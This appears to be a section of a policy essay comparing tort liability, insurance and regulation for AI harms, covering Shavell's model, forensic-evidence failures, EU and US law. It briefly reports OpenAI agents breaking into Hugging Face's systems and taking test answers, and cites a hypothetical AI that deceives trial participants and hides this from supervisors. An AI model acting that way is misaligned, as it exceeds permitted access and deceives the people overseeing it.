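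One advantage of liability is that nobody has to predict which systems will fail. An agency writing rules for chatbots, cars and hiring software will probably be too strict with some and too lax with others, whereas a duty to pay for harm applies to whatever goes wrong. Liability also makes use of what developers know about their own systems without the government having to find it out, and gives developers a reason to look for new safety measures, which an agency can hardly require.

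To get that last benefit, Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues for strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. It compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability. Under ordinary negligence law, the victim must prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Courts can demand more than common practice, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary safety standards therefore already carry some legal force. However, no standard can include a precaution that nobody has invented.

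Lawsuits can also compel disclosure, and an injured person can start one without waiting for a government to act. That matters most when the government owns the faulty system or a public body uses it, as with Horizon and face recognition in Detroit.

Weil accepts that courts may develop new rules too slowly. He wants legislatures to write them in advance, because companies make decisions based on what they expect to pay, not on awards that come years later. He would also require developers of dangerous systems to carry insurance, so they would have to convince a cautious insurer to cover them before release. He admits that this requirement is partly regulation.

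### Why a company might prefer not to know

Weil was answering *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which gave lawsuits the smaller role of filling gaps until governments regulated. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, briefly moved closer to Weil. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI because safety research was too young for detailed rules. By 2026 he thought that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that regulation was urgent.

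Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks. Suppose a company wonders whether its chatbot encourages some users to harm themselves. If the company runs a study that confirms this, a victim's lawyer can show the study to a jury. Without the study, victims may never connect their injuries with the chatbot. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the company a reason to make the chatbot safer, but also a reason to avoid studying its dangers.

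This is a serious problem for Weil. His argument that liability uses developers' private knowledge assumes that they want to have that knowledge. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI than for most products, because so much of the expertise needed to study its risks is inside the companies.

Insurers could require the studies, but their record is mixed. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes two decades of insurance against computer attacks. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers could not tell which precautions worked. Insurers relied on questionnaires and set most premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, so better security seldom lowered the premium. After an attack, the lawyers that insurers provided sometimes preferred not to put the findings in writing, in case somebody sued.

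Insurers have sometimes done better. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says that multi-factor authentication, a second check besides the password, became a standard precaution because insurers worried about attacks. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, according to the think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The association later published the guide that discredited the old signs of arson.

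Insurers could learn from fires because fires are common and hard to hide, whereas biased hiring decisions may be common but are easy to miss. Many insurers are now avoiding covering AI altogether. CSIS reports that by April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

### Shavell's four considerations

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gives a general way to choose between liability and regulation, based on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each approach costs to run.

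Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the middle two considerations into a formula. A company spends *x* on precautions and has a probability *p*(*x*) of causing an accident that does harm *h*. The expected cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But if the company has assets *y*, and victims sue with probability *q*, the expected cost to the company is only

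*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*).

Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm, the company has $20 million, and there is an even chance that the victims will sue. The company expects an accident to cost it 0.5 × $20 million = $10 million. A $1 million test that cut the probability of an accident from 5 to 3 per cent would prevent 0.02 × $100 million = $2 million of expected harm, so society should want it done. But the test would save the company only 0.02 × $10 million = $200,000, so the company will skip it.

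A regulator could require the test, but in Shavell's model the regulator cannot tell safe companies from dangerous ones, so it sets a single standard suited to the average risk, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Combining regulation and liability is usually best, because the regulator can then set a somewhat lower minimum and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies above it. But if victims rarely sue or companies have very little money, liability adds nothing, because no company does more than the minimum.

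AI developers usually know more about their own systems than a regulator does, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. But the organisations that use those systems may know much less. By the end of 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology had measured the errors of many face-recognition programs, while the Detroit police had not trained their officers in the dangers of misusing face recognition. In Shavell's model, a regulator that knows about a danger companies underestimate can correct their mistake by setting a standard.

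Whether a company can pay damages depends on the size of the harm. Tesla can pay for a fatal crash, but no AI developer could pay for a disaster costing trillions of dollars. Insurance would hardly help, since CSIS puts OpenAI's reported coverage at about $300 million.

The chance of a lawsuit varies even more. A family knows that a car has crashed, but a rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision. Some victims who know what happened still choose not to sue. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive instead asked for $100 million worth of computing and complete records of what the agents had done.

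The costs of running liability and regulation are harder to compare. Shavell counts legal services, the litigants' time and the operation of the courts as costs of liability. These arise only when there is a dispute, whereas regulation imposes costs for every system, including the harmless ones. But a single lawsuit can be very expensive. In the Horizon civil action, lawyers and the litigation funder took about 80 per cent of the settlement.

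These considerations suggest that lawsuits can catch many of the AI failures that cause visible, moderate injuries, such as those from car crashes. They are a poor main defence against biased hiring, because few victims will sue, or against a catastrophe, because nobody can pay the damages.

### How far does the forensic comparison hold?

Courts missed the weakness of hair comparison for more than a century, which seems a strong argument for regulation. But AI differs from forensic science in ways that could make its failures harder or easier to find.

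Someone refused a job or a longer stay in a nursing home may not know that a program was involved, whereas a defendant convicted on a hair match at least heard the examiner testify. Outsiders also find it harder to run their own tests, because a company controls access to its software. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that the secrecy of AI development makes it difficult or impossible to check developers' safety claims.

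Many customers have agreed to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute, usually without publishing anything. Naibel Benavides and Dillon Angulo were bystanders, so they had no sales contract with Tesla that could keep their case out of court. Confidential settlements also keep information about a dispute from the public.

Software also changes quickly. Laboratories could test the hairs from Santae Tribble's case decades after his trial because officials had kept them. But by the time a lawsuit over a software system reaches trial, the company may have deleted the version that caused the injury. Even if the claimant wins, the company can reply that the verdict concerns software it no longer uses.

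On the other hand, many AI systems keep logs. Once the hacker in the *Benavides* case had the car's data, he found the crash recording within minutes. Tests of AI systems are also easier to repeat. A hair examiner might make a few hundred comparisons in a study and answer differently the next time, but a tester can run a program on a million cases with known answers. To check hiring software for age bias, the tester could submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age.

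Some AI lawsuits involve damages large enough, or claimants wealthy enough, to pay for this kind of work. A judge can also rule against a software company without the risk of freeing a murderer. A company can correct every copy of its software with one update, much as the FBI laboratory could end bullet-lead analysis with one decision.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how short a delay can be. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, notes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. That is worrying for a company that is supposed to know its own systems best, but it is far shorter than the thirty years for bullet lead. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks by the end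 of September. Most people harmed by AI, however, lack a technology company's ability to recognise an intrusion.

A more basic difference is that the forensic record comes mostly from criminal trials, whereas people injured by an AI product bring civil suits. The reliability of the evidence was usually a side issue in those trials, as it was in the Horizon prosecutions. In a product suit, the main question is usually whether the product was defective.

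The forensic examiners also had little to lose by being wrong, because American law generally bars lawsuits against witnesses over their testimony. The forensic record therefore shows how long errors can last when the people who make them don't have to pay damages. Weil's argument depends on how much more careful an AI company becomes when it expects to pay damages, which the forensic record cannot show.

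In a civil suit, the injured person has to prove the case, normally with an expert, and American civil courts have rejected plaintiffs' experts far more often than criminal courts have rejected prosecutors' experts. Strict screening would have helped criminal defendants like Ray Krone, but in an AI case it will often help the company, because a sound theory about a new kind of failure may not yet have the published studies and known error rates that courts look for under *Daubert*. Ramakrishnan adds that willing experts may be scarce, since many specialists have worked for the leading developers or depend on them for access.

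The forensic record applies most directly to AI that prosecutors use as evidence, such as Cybercheck. One finding also applies to AI products, which is that people preparing for a trial seldom run the experiment that would settle whether a method works. But the record gives no reason to predict that faults in AI products will stay hidden for thirty or a hundred years.

### What a few years' delay costs

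Even a short delay can do a great deal of damage when software makes the decisions. The FBI ran bullet-lead tests in about 2,500 cases over some 25 years, or roughly 100 a year. Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions a year and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. If ten years pass before anyone discovers the fault, the number of wrong decisions is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 10 = 100,000.

This system would make 2,500 mistakes in three months, which equals the total number of cases in which the FBI ran its test. The next table shows the total number of mistakes for other delays and error rates.

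| Error rate | 1-year delay | 3-year delay | 10-year delay | 30-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |

Finding a fault in one year instead of ten prevents as many errors as making the system ten times more accurate.

Scale also makes a fault easier to notice. Suppose one wrong decision in 10,000 leads to a lawsuit that exposes the problem. An AI system that makes 10,000 wrong decisions a year should produce such a lawsuit in about a year. At the same rate, bullet-lead analysis would have needed about a century, even if the FBI had been wrong in all 100 of its cases every year. But if the lawsuit over the AI system takes three years, the system makes another 30,000 wrong decisions before the case ends.

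These totals count all errors equally, but a wrongly refused insurance payment is less serious than a wrongful conviction, and an appeal may correct the refusal within months. The AI system should also sometimes be compared with the people who made the decisions before it, rather than with a system that makes no errors. If those people got 3 per cent of the same million decisions wrong, the AI system would prevent 20,000 errors a year, and a regulator that delayed it for a year of testing would allow those errors to happen.

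### Harm that money cannot repair

Damages cannot undo a death, but the prospect of paying them can still make a company careful. This deterrent fails when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay. A company worth $10 billion can lose no more than that whether its system does $20 billion of damage or $2 trillion, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Weil notes that in an extreme case the legal system itself might stop working.

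Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes whose victims nobody could compensate. He proposes making companies pay for near misses through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish or deter.

In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, this would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages, in addition to $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

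The weak point is the 0.2 per cent estimate, because a jury that chose 0.02 per cent would award a tenth as much, and it is hard to see what evidence could show which figure was right. Weil replies that a regulator deciding how strict to be must make the same kind of estimate, earlier and with less information. That is fair, but a regulator can require an obvious precaution without defending an exact number, and can revise the rule later.

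Existing law is another obstacle. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to approve awards many times larger than the compensation. Weil's award would be 200 times the compensation. In *Benavides* the punitive damages are less than five times the compensation Tesla owes, and Tesla is contesting them.

Weil concedes that the scheme will also work badly if companies do not expect any smaller failures before a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan points out that a company facing ruin over one accident might take greater risks with its next system, hoping to earn enough to survive. Preventing a catastrophe therefore depends mainly on what companies are required to do before they use a system, and Weil accepts that some direct regulation may be necessary.

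### How could governments shorten the delays?

Hair comparison lasted so long partly because hardly anyone measured how often examiners were wrong. Requiring independent tests before release would prevent the same thing from happening with AI. But testing costs money and delays useful systems, and test conditions may differ from real use. Testers may not be independent either. Ramakrishnan observes that many leading outside testers used to work for AI companies, and that their organisations need those companies' cooperation to test anything. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence. Regulators could also slip test cases into a system's ordinary work after release, as one crime laboratory did with its firearms examiners.

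Once somebody sues, opposing experts need access to more than source code. Reading a breath tester's code can reveal an odd way of averaging readings, but a modern AI system learns much of its behaviour from data, so an expert may discover more by running it. Lawmakers could require companies to keep the logs and the version of the system involved in any serious incident, and to let both sides' experts test that version. Giving only a few experts access, in confidence, answers most of the objection companies will raise about trade secrets. In New Jersey, letting two outside firms examine a breath tester was enough to find a real fault. Claimants would still have to pay for a competent expert.

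Reporting rules would help outsiders see patterns in failures that companies now keep to themselves. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer them to stricter liability, and CSIS proposes a national database modelled on the one for aviation safety. Neither proposal would record every failure, because sometimes nobody can tell that AI played a part. If an attacker uses AI to write malicious software, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

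Companies will also be reluctant to report if every report invites a lawsuit. Keeping the reports confidential would encourage honesty but could hide evidence from the people who need it. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against a company that loses a lawsuit after failing to look for the harm or disclose it. That would give companies less reason to stay ignorant, though he doubts changes to liability law can fully solve the problem.

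A permanent scientific body could review AI systems without waiting for a request. The American reviews of forensic science in 2009 and 2016 began only because Congress and then the president asked for them. But governments can close such bodies. The Justice Department helped set up a National Commission on Forensic Science in 2013 and let it lapse in 2017. A two-year review might also describe AI systems that nobody uses anymore, so the body would have to publish quick test results as well as long reports.

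The cheapest remedy is probably for companies and public bodies to write to people when software played a large part in a decision about them, and again if someone discovers a serious fault. Robert Williams learned about the face match only because of an officer's remark, and Donald Gates stayed in prison after a task force had reviewed his examiner's work. Many people would ignore the letters, and companies would argue about what counts as a large part. A letter is also of limited use to someone who cannot find a lawyer.

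Courts could also change who has to prove what. Ramakrishnan suggests that when an AI system does something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the victim should be able to reach a jury without further evidence that the company was careless. English law did nearly the opposite to the sub-postmasters by presuming that the computer was right. The main objection is that companies will sometimes pay for harm that was not their fault, or settle weak claims to avoid a trial. This remedy may also reveal less about the cause of a failure, because a family that can win without explaining why a car did not brake has less reason to spend years finding out.

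### The new European rules

The European Union has chosen to make proof easier. It updated its 1985 rules on defective products in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so victims do not have to prove that the maker was careless. The maker can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update, for as long as it controls the software (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

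A victim must still show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but the directive makes both easier to prove. If the victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect when an obvious malfunction caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

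These rules address the problem that defeated many sub-postmasters, who could not get Horizon's error log without first showing why it mattered. They would not have helped with the sub-postmasters' losses, though. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive covers injuries to people but not lost money. Of the six American lawsuits over AI, the three about deaths would probably have qualified under such rules, but probably not those about the wrongful arrest, the refused insurance payments and the rejected job applications.

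Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law, and until it does, victims generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Januschewsky reported on 4 December 2026, five days before the deadline, that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have eased claims that require proof of fault, including some that the product rules don't cover. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act.

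The AI Act is prior regulation that requires companies to manage risks and provide human oversight for high-risk uses such as hiring. But the EU has postponed those duties until 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Until at least then, someone rejected by biased hiring software will have neither the Act's high-risk protections nor the extra help the withdrawn directive would have given.

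### American law

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, so injured people mostly rely on state law about negligence and defective products. Courts have not settled whether an AI system counts as a product. In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia* allowed product claims against Character.AI to go ahead, but the case settled before an appeals court could rule on the question.

Product law may also miss harm from a system that its developer is still testing or using internally, as Ramakrishnan notes. The Hugging Face break-in may have been such a case, since Porcaro reports that OpenAI's agents took the answers to a test of hacking ability. Porcaro thinks courts should treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting, which would make developers strictly liable. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports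 growing support for strict liability, but warns that it could discourage open-source AI, which developers release for others to run and modify. Developers cannot easily control what others do with a system once it is released.

California has moved from liability towards disclosure. In 2024 its governor vetoed a bill that would have made developers liable for certain harms. The law he signed in September 2025, S.B. 53, instead requires large developers to report their systems' risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff write that for an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, the law caps the penalty at $1 million, at most a thousandth of that damage. They still think California was right to concentrate on reporting, because insurers and regulators need the information. Victims can also bring ordinary lawsuits, so a developer could owe more than the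 penalty.

Congress has been considering both liability after harm occurs and checks before models are released. According to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026), Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers and operators to face civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents. Other senators have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that they had published no text, so it was unclear how far the bill would limit lawsuits under state law. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they plan bills that would require independent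 testing of advanced systems and address companies' liability.
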